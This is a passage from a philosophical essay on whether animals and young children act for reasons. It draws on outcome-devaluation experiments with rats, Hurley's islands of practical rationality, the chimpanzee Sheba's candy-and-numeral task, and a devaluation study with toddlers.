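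Niederl expects the objection that Ruth would need to understand intentions before she could understand reasons, and he answers it with an experiment on pigs by Held and colleagues. They taught a subordinate pig that food would be in the place where it had last found some. Then they hid food in new places, let only that pig find it, and afterwards released it together with a dominant pig that did not know where the food was. The dominant pig soon gave up searching and followed the other one. Niederl thinks the best explanation is that it realised the other pig knew where the food was and wanted to go there. He may be right, but a pig might also learn to follow any companion that walks straight ahead instead of rooting about. And even if the dominant pig did understand what the other one knew and wanted, it would be understanding another pig's mind, and it might still follow for a very good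 reason without having any thought about what made following a good idea.

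## Rats pressing a lever: action that follows means and ends

Watching Malcolm's dog run to the oak doesn't show why it ran. It may have wanted the cat and taken it to be in the oak, or the sight of a fleeing cat may simply have set it running. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If an animal acts in order to get food, it should act less once it stops wanting the food, and also once the action stops bringing the food. Psychologists have tried both changes, mostly with rats.

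In a typical experiment, a hungry rat spends one session a day in a small chamber with a lever and a recess in the wall. Pressing the lever sends a food pellet into the recess. The rat soon presses readily and keeps going to the recess. The experiments suggest that the rat presses the lever because it wants food and thinks pressing will get some, but that it doesn't go to the recess for the same kind of reason, although an onlooker would explain both actions that way.

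### When the response stops bringing food

Going to the recess is rather like salivating there. Food makes an animal salivate, and once food has arrived in one place often enough, the place alone has the same effect. Psychologists call this classical or Pavlovian conditioning. The animal does not salivate in order to get the food, since it goes on salivating even under an *omission schedule*, in which the response itself cancels the food. Hurley reports in *Making sense of animals* that rats likewise keep going to the usual place when going there stops the food from arriving. But they press the lever less when pressing no longer produces food.

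The approaching animal may think that approaching works and not have noticed that it would do better by staying away. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested something like this about chicks that the psychologist Wayne Hershberger had studied. The chicks kept approaching a food bowl although they got the food only about 30 per cent of the time, and Allen and Bekoff thought this might be often enough to maintain their belief that approaching works.

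Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, answered with the record of a single pigeon. The pigeon pecked at a small visual signal because the signal had always come before food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked, and the pecking died away. But once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, which restarted the pecking. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

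A belief that pecking brings food does not easily explain this. The pigeon got food when it did not peck, which should have weakened any such belief, but that food restored the pecking. The pigeon had learned that the signal meant food, and this made it peck, whatever the pecking led to.

### When the food loses its value

In the other kind of test, known as outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the animal want the reward less. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), taught hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. For some of the rats, they then paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Other rats received both the pellets and the injections, but at separate times. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but pressing now produced nothing.

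Leaving out the pellets at this stage is essential, because if pressing had still produced them, the rats could have learned during the test that it now led to something nasty. Without them, the rats had to rely on two things they had learned on separate occasions, that pressing brought pellets and that the pellets were bad. The rats for which pellets had been paired with illness pressed less than the others. They seem to have combined the two facts, much as a person stops going to a shop after coming to dislike the only thing it sells.

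These rats had eaten pellets and fallen ill several times, so they had tasted the pellets again after the first illness. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson later found that tasting the food again mattered. They let thirsty rats press for a sugar solution in one session and then made them ill once. The rats pressed less at the next test only if they had tasted the solution again before it. Otherwise they pressed as much as rats whose illness had come too late to put them off sugar. But the illness made the rats less inclined to push open the panel in front of the recess, whether or not they had tasted the solution again.

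Hurley finds this strange because the drop in approach shows that the rats already knew, in some sense, that they had gone off sugar, yet they kept pressing until they were reminded of it. Balleine and Dickinson's explanation, which they call *incentive learning*, makes the rats seem less odd. They propose that the illness forms a hidden connection with the sugar, and that the rat finds out it now dislikes sugar only by tasting it. Similarly, a woman who was sick the night after eating a prawn curry might order it again a month later and find at the first mouthful that she can't stand it. Her order wasn't irrational, since she still thought she liked prawn curry.

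A sudden craving can also make rats approach something at once. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an online essay, describes rats that had learned to expect a spray of salt water when a stick appeared. When injections made them suddenly crave salt, they went straight to the stick and gnawed it, although this time there was no spray.

### Sixteen rats, a lever and a chain

The contrast between pressing and approach is less simple than this suggests. Robert Rescorla trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then made them ill once after one of the foods. The rats immediately did less of whichever action had earned that food, without tasting it again. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) suspected that the panel explained why their results differed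 from Rescorla's. Their rats pressed the lever and then pushed the panel to reach the reward, whereas Rescorla's rats had no panel, so the lever or chain was the last thing they had to operate before getting the food.

To test this, the experimenters removed the panel and made 16 thirsty rats perform two actions in order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse. They practised for water over 15 sessions. After a session without any reward, they worked for a 20 per cent sugar solution for one half-hour session. The experimenters then injected eight rats with lithium chloride immediately, to turn them against the sugar, and the other eight six hours later, too late to have that effect. Until then the groups had behaved alike. In the sugar session, the immediate group averaged 5.8 first actions and 6.9 last actions a minute, and the delayed group averaged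 5.5 and 6.5.

The next day, all the rats had half an hour with the lever and the chain but no reward. The immediate group performed the last action less than the delayed group, but the groups did not differ reliably in the first action. The experimenters compared the groups using *F*, a statistic that measures the difference between groups relative to the ordinary variation among rats. If the treatment made no difference, *F* would tend to be around 1, and with this many rats a value above about 4.6 counts as reliable by the usual standard. It was 11.9 for the last action and below 1 for the first. When the experimenters later let the rats earn the sugar again, the immediate group soon cut down on both actions.

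A second experiment tested whether the first action depended on tasting the sugar again. Another 16 rats had similar training, and all received the injection immediately after the sugar session. The next day, with the lever and chain out of the chamber, half received 30 small servings of the sugar solution and half received 30 servings of water. In the later test, the rats that had tasted the sugar performed the first action less than those that had tasted only water (*F* = 7.0). The two groups did not differ in the last action.

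The groups were small, but the results agree with several earlier experiments, and they correct the simple contrast. The lever press was the first action for half of the rats and the last action for the other half. So whether an action responds to devaluation at once seems to depend on how close it comes to the reward, not on whether it is a press or an approach. Balleine and colleagues think two processes are probably involved. Close to the reward, the sight of the lever or chain excites the rat because it goes with food, as the signal excited the pigeon. Earlier in the sequence, the rat acts on how valuable it has found the reward to be.

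They also cite evidence from rats with damage to one part of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region. In these rats, signals for food no longer boosted pressing, but pressing still fell when the food lost its value. Damage to a neighbouring part had the opposite effect: signals still boosted pressing, but pressing no longer fell when the food lost its value. Still, Balleine and colleagues leave open the possibility that a single process explains their results. For example, the last action might be tied to the sugar's most noticeable features, which the illness would spoil first.

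Pressing does not always pass these tests. After long training, rats may keep pressing for food they no longer want, because the pressing has become a habit. The same movement can therefore be a means to food at first and a habit a few weeks later, and an observer could not tell which it was from the movement alone.

### The criterion that Heyes and Dickinson drew

In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson proposed a criterion for intentional action based on such tests. They argued that an animal's action should be explained by belief and desire only if there is experimental evidence that it results from a rational interaction between a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action brings it about. The action must therefore respond both to changes in the goal's value and to changes in whether the action achieves the goal. The rats' approach meets only the first requirement. Their lever pressing meets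 both, although an animal may first have to find out that the goal has changed in value.

The criterion also gives a clearer answer to Davidson's missile example. Suppose an engineer connects a heat-seeking missile's fins the wrong way round, so that the turns that should bring it towards the aeroplane take it away instead. An ordinary missile will keep making the same useless turns, as the approaching rats keep approaching. But a rat presses less when its lever stops working. This gives us a reason, which we lack for the missile, to explain the rat's pressing by what it wants and expects.

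Allen and Bekoff object that no experiment can test a single belief on its own, since we can always explain a surprising result by changing some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and give an example. An experimenter might make hungry rats thirsty instead, find that they work no differently for sugar solution, and conclude that their action is not intentional. But earlier studies showed that the change does affect what rats do if they have already had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. So a failed test may mean only that the experimenter changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson still insist that something must count against an explanation in terms of belief and desire, since otherwise we could explain a sunflower's turning towards the sun in the same way.

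They also argue that we should look for this evidence in unnatural situations. Animals have evolved to suit their surroundings, so even a fixed response will usually look sensible in their normal habitat. Approaching food is nearly always a good way to get it, so to find out whether an animal approaches for that reason, an experimenter has to make approaching a bad way to get it. Researchers have since used such tests with young children and can adapt them to language models.

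But someone could build a machine that passed both tests. It might record which action led to which result, separately record how much each result was worth, and choose accordingly. Many people would hesitate to conclude that it had reasons of its own, and a lingualist could say that the rat is just a machine of this kind. The criterion specifies what evidence we need before we attribute beliefs and desires to an animal, but it does not explain what makes the resulting reasons the *animal's* reasons, which Hurley tries to do.

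### Hurley's holism of intentional agency

Hurley starts from action rather than from belief, as Davidson did. She is willing to suppose that reasons for belief require concepts, but she denies that this would settle whether reasons for action do too, because a reason for doing something is not a reason for believing that one should do it. For example, you may have good reasons both to go to a friend's party and to stay at home and work, and they remain good reasons even though you can't do both. If they were reasons for believing "I should go" and "I should not go", it would be hard to see how both could be good, since the two beliefs can't both be true.

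Her first condition for having reasons of one's own is the *holism of intentional agency*, which means that what an agent does depends on its ends and its perceived means together, and either can vary while the other stays fixed. A rat will press the lever if pressing gets food and the rat wants that food, but not if either is false. So the two kinds of test that Heyes and Dickinson require also provide evidence for holism.

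Hurley took the idea largely from Davidson, who also held that beliefs and desires explain actions only in combination. But she applies it mainly to perceptions and intentions to move, and she drops his demand for concepts. She defines conceptual abilities as the ability to take a thought apart, recombine its elements and use them in any context. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, someone with these abilities can work out that Ann is taller than Carl, and can reason the same way about trees, prices or exam marks. A rat doesn't need such abilities to combine wanting sugar with knowing how to get it. It can have a reason in one setting that it can't carry over to another, which Hurley calls an "island" of practical rationality. She thinks acting for a reason requires some ability to generalise, but not an unlimited one.

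Hurley calls it a quibble to object that animals have simple concepts if they can recombine ends and means. She notes that conceptual abilities have no agreed definition, and that she could restate her view to say that animals without *full* conceptual abilities can act for reasons. This answer avoids Keil's complaint that words such as "rudimentary" hide the disagreement, because both sides can describe what the rat can and can't do without using that word. Hurley also leaves consciousness aside. She argues that people can have unconscious reasons that are still their own, so it would be unfair to demand that animals be conscious of theirs.

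### Why a thermostat does not act for reasons

A thermostat meets a simple form of the first condition. With its target at 20 degrees, it turns the heating on when the room is at 17 and off at 22. Its output depends on both the target and the room's temperature, so changing the target can change what it does at the same temperature. Hurley does not think that a thermostat acts for reasons, so she needs another condition.

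She finds it in the *possibility of mistake*. An agent must be able to pursue one goal in the wrong way, and this must differ from pursuing some other goal in the right way. Suppose the thermostat keeps the room at 23 degrees. We could say that it has failed to keep the room at 20, or that it has succeeded in keeping it at 23. If we know only how the device tends to respond, both descriptions fit equally well. Making the device more complicated may not help, since that could just make its pattern of responses more complicated.

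Hurley considers several ways to make a control system more sophisticated. It could predict the results of its output instead of waiting for them, as we do when we reach for a cup without watching our hand the whole way. It could also simulate possible actions before choosing one, or balance several targets. A system that predicts can predict wrongly, but Hurley regards this as a local glitch, like a faulty part, rather than a mistake by the whole animal. She thinks an animal may need greater complexity and flexibility to make mistakes, but she doubts that they are enough.

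Hurley therefore adds the idea of function, which she takes from Ruth Millikan. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. So evolution can create a gap between what something does and what it is supposed to do. Hurley is inclined to say that an animal can take the wrong means to an end if it is flexible enough and its abilities have this kind of history.

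Rats did not evolve to press levers, so the function must belong to something more general, such as the rat's ability to learn what gets it food. We can then ask whether rats that press in the tests without reward are failing to get sugar or succeeding at something else, such as making the lever click. The devaluation test helps us decide. Rats that have learned that sugar is unpleasant press less, even though the lever still clicks. So the rats were pressing to get sugar, and pressing was a mistake when no sugar came.

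It is not obvious, though, that function can make a reason the animal's own. The chicks' need explained why Steward's bird built a nest, but it may not have been the bird's reason. Heyes and Dickinson likewise say that the rationality that matters belongs to the individual animal's psychological processes, not to evolution. Hurley can accept both points, because she does not say that evolution's purpose is the rat's reason. The rat's reason is that pressing gets sugar, and the evolutionary background only helps to make it true that the rat is trying to get sugar and can fail. Hurley requires flexibility as well as a function. The mating behaviour of the hammer orchid's wasp has an evolved function, which mating with a flower does not fulfil, but the wasp may not be flexible enough for the failure to count as its own mistake. A thermostat has a function, given by its makers, but lacks the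 flexibility.

Hurley admits that she has no decisive argument that the two together are enough. Her best defence is that concepts and language don't solve the problem either. Saul Kripke, discussing Wittgenstein, argued that nothing about a person's past behaviour or state of mind seems to settle which rule they are following. For example, someone might correctly infer that one colleague outranks another but fail to draw the parallel inference about the sizes of two trees. They may have made a mistake with a general rule, or they may be correctly following a rule that covers only social matters. Explaining the rule wouldn't settle which, because the same question arises about what the words mean. Hurley thinks that only something outside the person can settle it. If she is right, speakers and rats both depend on outside conditions for having one reason and not another, so a lingualist can't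 fairly hold this against rats alone, though this doesn't prove that rats make mistakes in the full sense.

### Why the mechanism need not mirror the reasoning

When we explain the rat's pressing, we mention an end, a means and their combination. Hurley argues that an animal or a person can have reasons without a matching part of the brain for each of these. She distinguishes the *animal level*, at which we make sense of what an animal does by its perceptions and intentions, from the *subanimal level*, at which we describe the mechanisms that make this possible. She sees no competition between the two. In complex systems, many small internal changes can produce a pattern in behaviour that corresponds to none of them individually, and different mechanisms can produce the same ability.

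The usual worry about such a view is that behaviour could mislead us. A machine with an enormous table listing the right response to every possible situation would behave just like a rational agent, although it would only be looking up the answers. Hurley calls worries about look-up tables overwrought and biologically irrelevant. Brains are not tables, and if a brain turned out to be a "reliable but interpretatively inscrutable bowl of spaghetti", she would not think its owner any less rational.

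Hurley is persuasive that we should not demand a neat match. People explained one another's actions correctly long before anyone knew what neurons were, and discovering that our brains were untidy would not show that nobody had ever acted for a reason. But the mechanism may still be relevant. The pigeon's pecking looked like an attempt to get food, but a finding about what controlled the pecking ruled this out. Hurley could fairly reply that the experimenters discovered this from behaviour under unusual conditions, without looking inside the pigeon. Her view works best if "behaviour" includes what the animal *would* do if its circumstances changed, as well as what it has done so far.

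### Sterelny and Godfrey-Smith on everyday psychology

Two philosophers who commented on Hurley's 2003 article doubted whether she was using the right vocabulary. Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with her that many animals are neither full intentional agents nor mere stimulus-response systems, and that we need a map of the systems in between. But he doubts that we should base the map on *folk psychology*, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they want, believe and intend. If this practice exists mainly to help people understand one another, act together and decide who is to blame, we have no use for it with animals, because those needs don't arise in our dealings with them. And if it describes the working parts of the human mind incorrectly, we have little reason to expect it to describe a rat's correctly.

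Godfrey-Smith (2003), in *Folk Psychology Under Stress*, points out that Hurley's project depends on an unresolved question about what everyday psychology is for. When we say that someone wants a drink, we may be trying to pick out a real part of the causal organisation of her mind, or interpreting her behaviour as a whole. *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World*, a discussion of Sterelny's work, credits Godfrey-Smith with the term "wiring-and-connection facts" for facts about a creature's internal organisation and how that organisation tracks the world. It also places Sterelny's view somewhere in the middle, since he thinks that everyday psychology gets some fundamental features of the human mind right. His objection is to using it as the guide to other species' minds.

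Hurley replies that interpreting animals is often useful. Farmers, hunters and herders have worked with animals throughout history, and she suspects that many people have coordinated their actions with animals far more than with people from distant cultures. A shepherd can benefit from knowing what the dog is trying to do, even if the dog does not interpret the shepherd. She also thinks we can have reasons to interpret animals besides usefulness. We want to understand people in history books and novels whom we will never meet, and she sees no reason why a similar interest in animals should be illegitimate. She answers the complaint that such interpretations reveal as much about us as about the animals by saying that the same is true when we interpret people. It does not trouble her that explanations by reasons are a poor guide to the underlying mechanisms, because she does not expect the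 two to match.

These replies show that interpreting animals is natural and often worthwhile, but not that the interpretations are true. Hurley imagines, without claiming it as history, that our ancestors became so fond of explaining things in terms of minds that they found spirits in trees and stones. That must also have felt natural, and she supposes it did them some good overall. If everyday psychology is to apply to rats but not to stones, something outside it must constrain its use.

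Sterelny has a point that the experiments supply a good deal of the explanation. From everyday psychology alone, we would have wrongly concluded that the pigeon pecked to get food, and probably nobody would have guessed that a rat must taste sugar again before it stops working for it. But Heyes and Dickinson built their tests from two everyday ideas, wanting something and expecting an action to bring it about, and the tests distinguished pressing from approach, which had looked alike. A map of the rat's control systems might describe the same brain regions and learning processes without those ideas, but we would need them to explain why a rat that has gone off sugar leaves the lever alone.

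## Sheba and the two dishes of candy: reasons tied to one context

Hurley's main example of an "island" of practical rationality is a chimpanzee called Sheba. She could get the larger of two helpings of candy when she chose between two numerals, but she kept getting the smaller one when she chose between the candies themselves.

In *Responses to quantity*, Boysen and Berntson (1995) had one chimpanzee choose between two dishes of candy while another watched. The dishes held different amounts, from one to six pieces. The experimenter gave the dish the first chimpanzee pointed to to the watching chimpanzee, and the first chimpanzee got the other dish. For example, if the dishes held one candy and four, Sheba would get four by pointing to the dish with one, and one by pointing to the dish with four.

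Neither chimpanzee learned to choose the smaller amount consistently. After roughly 300 trials, they chose it about half the time at best. But Boysen had already taught Sheba to use Arabic numerals, so the experimenters put numerals in the dishes instead of candy. If the numerals were 1 and 4, pointing to the 1 earned four candies. Sheba began choosing the smaller numeral at once. When the experimenters switched back to candy, she went back to pointing to the larger amount.

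To Sheba, the numerals were more than shapes that had once brought her food. *Counting in Chimpanzees* (Boysen, 1993) describes how she learned them. She first matched one, two or three gumdrops to cards with the same number of markers, and numerals later replaced the cards. After about two years of such tasks, her teachers hid oranges in two of three places around the laboratory. Sheba had to visit the places, come back and pick the numeral for the total. She did well from the first session, both with oranges and when the teachers hid numerals instead. If she found a 3 and a 1, for example, she had to pick the 4.

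The next study removed the companion, in case Sheba's mistake had something to do with sharing or rivalry. Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996), in *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees*, tested five chimpanzees, and the experimenter took the chosen candies away. All five were still choosing the larger amount after 400 trials. With numerals, all five shifted immediately towards the smaller one. With candy, they tended to do worse as the difference between the two amounts grew, even though that was when a mistake lost them the most candy. They seem to have been drawn to the larger pile, more strongly the larger it was, rather than confused about the rule.

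Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson (1999), in *Overcoming response bias using symbolic representations of number by chimpanzees*, then paired candy with numerals. One dish might hold four candies and the other the numeral 1, so that pointing to the numeral earned four candies. With two piles of candy, the chimpanzees again chose the smaller amount less often than chance. With one pile and one numeral, they chose it more often than chance, and about as often as with two numerals. Three of the five did as well with mixed pairs as with two numerals, but the other two were at chance, one because it kept choosing the candy whatever the amounts, and the other because it kept choosing the numeral.

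### Islands of practical rationality

Hurley compares Sheba's pointing at candy with the rats' approach to the food recess, which continued even when it stopped the food from coming. Pointing at a numeral is more like pressing the lever, since it depends on what the action brings. But the rats performed two different actions, approaching and pressing, whereas Sheba made the same gesture at the candies and the numerals. Hurley suggests that the numerals made a reason available to Sheba, roughly that pointing to the smaller one would get her more candy, and that she could not apply this reason to the candies themselves.

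Someone with the abilities that Hurley calls conceptual could separate the relation "smaller gets larger" from the things it relates, and apply it to candies, bananas or money as easily as to numerals. Hurley argues that Sheba may lack this general ability and still act for a reason when the numerals are present.

Hurley also imagines a monkey that has seen A dominate B, and B dominate C, but has never seen A and C together. The monkey works out that A dominates C and can use this for several purposes, perhaps to decide whose food to leave alone or whom to stay close to when C is in a bad mood. Yet when tree A has more fruit than tree B, and B has more than tree C, the monkey may be unable to make the same inference and work out that A has more than C. Evolution might have given monkeys the ability to rank only their companions, because that was where ranking was most useful. The monkey's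 ends and means combine flexibly within its social life, as Hurley's first condition requires, but it has no corresponding reason to go to tree A.

She claims only that such a monkey is possible, but some evidence supports her. Wild primates seem to make these inferences about rank from a young age, but in laboratories they need intensive training to make them about objects. That training can work. *Processing of ordinality and transitivity by chimps* (Boysen, 1993) describes an experiment in which Gillan tested three chimpanzees with a series of boxes. One consistently chose the box that the order of the series favoured, the second was inconsistent, and the third did so only in a second test. Gillan concluded that this kind of inference does not need language. If he was right, an animal's island can grow with practice, and its limits at any one time may reflect the animal's experience as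 much as its species.

Hurley gives another possible example. She speculates that chimpanzees can take account of what others have seen when they compete over food, but not when they cooperate. In one cooperative test, a helper watches someone put food in one of two boxes. After the helper leaves, the chimpanzee sees the boxes switched. The helper then returns and points to the wrong box, and chimpanzees follow this advice, as if they had not noticed that the helper missed the switch. But when a low-ranking chimpanzee competes with a dominant one, it goes more often for food that the dominant one did not see anyone hide. Hurley grants that the low-ranking chimpanzee may only have learned not to try for food that was hidden while that particular rival was present.

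### Whether the numerals only help Sheba to hold back

Boysen and Berntson explain Sheba's behaviour differently. They think that the sight of a large pile of candy produces a strong tendency to choose it, which interferes with a rule she has learned. Numerals don't produce this tendency, so she can follow the rule. Similarly, a driver may know that she should not brake hard on ice, and would say so in a written test, but still stamp on the pedal when the car begins to slide. She has the same reason in the car as in the test, but in the car she reacts before she can act on it.

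Hurley calls her account "scaffolding" because the symbols support a reason that would not otherwise be available to Sheba. On the rival account, Sheba had the reason all along and the symbols only removed an obstacle to acting on it. Hurley admits that the two accounts are hard to tell apart in practice, but they have different consequences for her argument. If Sheba had the reason when she faced the candy and could not act on it, her failure would not show that her reasons are tied to one context, any more than the driver's failure does.

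Sheba's quick success with numerals seems to favour the rival account. Nobody taught her the reversed rule again when the numerals were introduced, and her earlier number training had rewarded her for matching amounts, not for choosing the smaller one. She must have learned the rule while choosing between candies and then applied it to numerals immediately, which is the sort of transfer she is supposed to be unable to make. Hurley could answer that Sheba had learned only what tended to follow what, and that she needed the numerals to treat this as a reason to choose one dish. But then we would need evidence, apart from her failure with the candies, that she did not already treat it as a reason.

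Hurley relies mainly on the mixed pairs. She argues that if the chimpanzees' difficulty were holding back from food, they should find a mixed pair harder than two piles of candy, because turning down candy for a numeral must take more restraint than turning down a larger pile for a smaller one. Yet most of them found the mixed pairs easier. This is a good objection to an account that assumes the candy always attracts the animal equally. But Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson expected the numeral to make the animal judge both dishes by number, which would weaken the candy's attraction, and they designed the mixed pairs to test this. Their result therefore fits both their account and Hurley's. One of the five chimpanzees kept choosing the candy, and Hurley also notes that later work with mixed pairs gave different results.

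She also cites a result that is harder to explain as a failure of restraint. When the experimenters replaced the candies with rocks, the chimpanzees did not improve significantly, even though there was no longer any food to resist. Perhaps a habit of choosing the larger of any two groups of objects was still interfering, rather than an urge to reach for food.

The presence of a numeral does not always stop chimpanzees from choosing the larger amount of candy either. During the early number training, Boysen showed Sheba and two other chimpanzees a numeral on a screen and asked them to choose the group with that many gumdrops. They ignored the screen and consistently chose the larger group. Once cards with markers replaced the gumdrops, they learned to look at the screen. The numeral in this task only indicated which group to choose, whereas in the mixed pairs it was itself one of the options,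 and that difference may matter.

The clearest case of a symbol adding an ability, rather than removing a temptation, comes from a task with no food among the options. Some chimpanzees had learned to choose a heart-shaped token when they saw two identical objects and a diagonal one when they saw two different objects. Experimenters then showed them a pair such as AA and let them choose between BB and EF. They picked BB, the pair with the same relation, well above chance and without further training. David Premack had found some evidence of this ability in chimpanzees without such tokens, but only after a great deal of training. This supports Hurley's general idea that symbols can make a relation usable, but it doesn't show that they did so for Sheba, who apparently had the relation already.

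Children have trouble with a similar task, the *windows task*, devised by James Russell and colleagues. A child points to one of two closed boxes, one of which contains chocolate. If the child points to the box with the chocolate, the experimenter gets it; otherwise the child does. After the child has had some practice, the experimenter uses boxes with windows that only the child can see through. To get the chocolate, the child now has to point to the box that is visibly empty. In the original 1991 study, three-year-olds and autistic children tended to keep pointing to the chocolate.

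Three-year-olds failed the task whether or not there was an opponent to deceive, so Russell thought their difficulty was in holding back from pointing at something they wanted, rather than in understanding deception. In a later study by Hala and Russell, children did better when they had an ally or turned an arrow on a dial instead of pointing with a finger. Hala and Russell suggested, citing Boysen, that the arrow and the ally put some symbolic distance between the child and the chocolate.

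Unlike Sheba, the children did not improve right from the first trial. If they had already known the rule and the arrow had only removed the urge to point, they should have succeeded straight away. It seems they had not learned the rule during practice and worked it out with the arrow's help, which is closer to scaffolding. But the task may be easier than it first seemed, because another group failed to replicate the original result and found that three-year-olds could do it. Russell and his colleagues also did not ask the children who failed why they had pointed where they did. Children, unlike chimpanzees, can answer that question, and a reply such as "I know it's wrong, but I can't help it" would have helped to decide between the accounts.

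### Apes and monkeys that managed without numerals

Later experiments showed that some animals can learn to choose the smaller amount of visible food without symbols. Vlamings, Uher and Call (2006), in *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task*, tested 18 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans with raisins or pieces of grape. The apes chose between one piece and four, or between none and four. On half the trials they saw the food, and on the other half coloured lids covered the dishes. They had already learned which colour went with which amount.

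At first the apes all tended to choose the larger amount. By the last ten of 30 sessions, two chimpanzees, two bonobos and two orangutans were reliably choosing the smaller amount in every condition. Individuals varied widely, with no reliable difference between species. A chimpanzee called Sandra chose one visible raisin over four on every trial, and an empty dish over four raisins on 97.5 per cent of trials. Another chimpanzee, Jahaga, chose the empty dish on only 2.5 per cent.

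The lids helped, but not in the first ten sessions. If the sight of food had been the whole problem, covering it should have helped at once, as the numerals helped Sheba. But the apes had also spent many sessions learning to choose the colour for four raisins, and they had to overcome that habit too. Even with the lids on, they found it harder to choose nothing over four raisins than one over four. This suggests that they were thinking of the amounts under the lids, not just learning which colour to point to, and that thinking of four raisins was tempting, though less so than seeing them.

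Monkeys can also succeed with enough training. Murray, Kralik and Wise (2005), in *Learning to inhibit prepotent responses*, let six rhesus macaques choose between one half-peanut and four. In the first session they chose the smaller amount on only 11 per cent of trials. All six reached 90 per cent, after an average of 1,087 trials, though one took about 340 and another more than 2,700. Most were soon choosing at random, stayed at that level for hundreds of trials, and then improved again.

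Murray and colleagues suggest that the larger amount gradually lost value for the monkeys because choosing it brought so little, while the smaller amount gained value. If so, a monkey that succeeds after training need not be resisting the larger amount, because it now finds the single half-peanut more attractive. It also need not be choosing the half-peanut in order to get four. To test whether it is, an experimenter would have to change what the choice brought and see how soon the monkey changed its behaviour. Success after a thousand trials is weaker evidence about an animal's reasons than Sheba's sudden success.

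Another experiment, with four cotton-top tamarins (small South American monkeys), casts doubt on restraint as a complete explanation. The tamarins consistently chose three pieces of food over one and received nothing, although choosing the one would have earned them three. The experimenters then changed the rule so that a tamarin that chose the single piece received that piece, and all four learned to choose it. When the original rule returned, they solved the task they had failed. They had therefore been able to turn down the three pieces, but may have had trouble seeing the single piece as something to choose until they had chosen it and eaten it.

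Sheba's difficulty could have had a similar source, but the immediate effect of the numerals suggests temptation more than a missing option.

Sheba seems to have known which dish to point to but been unable to do it with the candy in front of her, so she is a doubtful example of a reason that fails to transfer. This would not trouble Hurley much, since she says her argument doesn't depend on how these experiments turn out. She uses them to show what a reason tied to one context would be like, and the imaginary monkey is a better example of that than Sheba.

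### Whether a reason that does not transfer is still a reason

Reasons seem to be general. If A outranking B and B outranking C supports a conclusion about rank, the same pattern should support a similar conclusion about fruit. A monkey that can draw only the conclusion about rank may therefore have just a useful trick. Hurley also requires some ability to generalise, but she sees no ground for demanding complete generality, since nobody can infer everything that follows from their reasons.

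Sheba's choices with numerals have some generality. Pointing to the 3 is right when the other numeral is 4 and wrong when it is 2, so she could not have chosen correctly just by favoring particular numerals. If she switched to the larger numeral as soon as the experimenter let her keep the dish she pointed to, that would be further evidence that she was acting for a reason.

People also reason well in some contexts and badly in others. Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which they should turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Between 90 and 95 per cent of people get this wrong. Yet Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that people do well when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement. If the rule is that whoever borrows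 the family car must fill the tank, most of us would see that we should check the person who borrowed the car and the person who left the tank empty. We would have a good reason for checking them, even if we couldn't apply the same reasoning to the cards.

Hurley says that people have conceptual abilities but don't always use them, and that what people say can show this. The comparison still helps her, because the reason for checking the empty tank is a reason whether or not we solve the card problem.

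A different objection is that the monkey has no reason even within its island. Ben (2010), in *On Reasons and Animals*, an exchange on a philosophy blog, accepts that monkeys are agents and that their behaviour makes sense. But he denies that moving from "A dominates B" and "B dominates C" to "A dominates C" gives the monkey a reason to believe the conclusion. He argues that having a reason in this sense means having a justification, and that only a creature that can reflect on a justification can receive one. He thinks that for the monkey, nothing is better justified after the step than before. When we say otherwise, he says, we are imagining ourselves in the monkey's place and speaking metaphorically.

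The blog's author replied with a distinction from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A creature may be *entitled* to a belief without being able to think about what entitles it, but it has a *justification* only if it can understand and reflect on its reasons. The author held that the monkey is entitled to its conclusion but not justified, and used "reason" for whatever entitles it. This doesn't fully settle the disagreement, because Ben could agree that the monkey is entitled to its conclusion and still refuse to call that having a reason.

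Hurley separates reasons for action from reasons for belief, so she has another possible reply to Ben. She could concede his point about the monkey's belief about rank and still claim that the monkey has a reason for what it *does* with that information. Ben would resist this too. He says that when a monkey leaps into a tree because a predator is coming, the predator explains the leap but justifies it only to us.

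However, Ben's word "explains" also covers the case of Sandis's man, who missed his lecture because he overslept, and the predator does more than explain the monkey's leap in that sense. The leap depends on where the monkey takes the predator to be and on its wanting to get away, and if either were different, the monkey would do something else. Ben may be right that the monkey can't consider whether the predator justifies the leap. That casts doubt on whether the monkey responds to the predator *as* a reason, but the predator may still be what the monkey is acting on.

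## Infants and toddlers: acting on reasons before stating them

A one-year-old can't explain why she does things, but two years later she will be giving reasons for wanting one thing and not another. By studying children, we can therefore ask whether the reasons people state grow out of reasons they were already acting on before they could speak. We can't ask this about monkeys or rats, because they never learn to state their reasons.

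### Children who tire of a cartoon

Klossek, Russell and Dickinson (2008) gave children between about 18 months and four years old an outcome devaluation test, like the one in which rats stopped pressing for food they no longer wanted. The children touched pictures on a screen to play short cartoon clips. Each of two pictures played clips from a different series. The experimenters then showed the clips from one series repeatedly until the children were tired of them. Finally, they let the children touch the pictures again, but neither picture played anything, as in the rats' test.

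Children between two and four mostly touched the picture for the series they were not tired of. Children under two did not adjust in this way, and *Infants in Control* (Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues, 2025) dates this kind of sensitivity to about age two. When touching the pictures still played something, children of all ages preferred the fresh series, so the youngest had tired of the other one too. The youngest children were rather like Balleine and Dickinson's rats, which kept working for sugar they no longer liked until they tasted it again.

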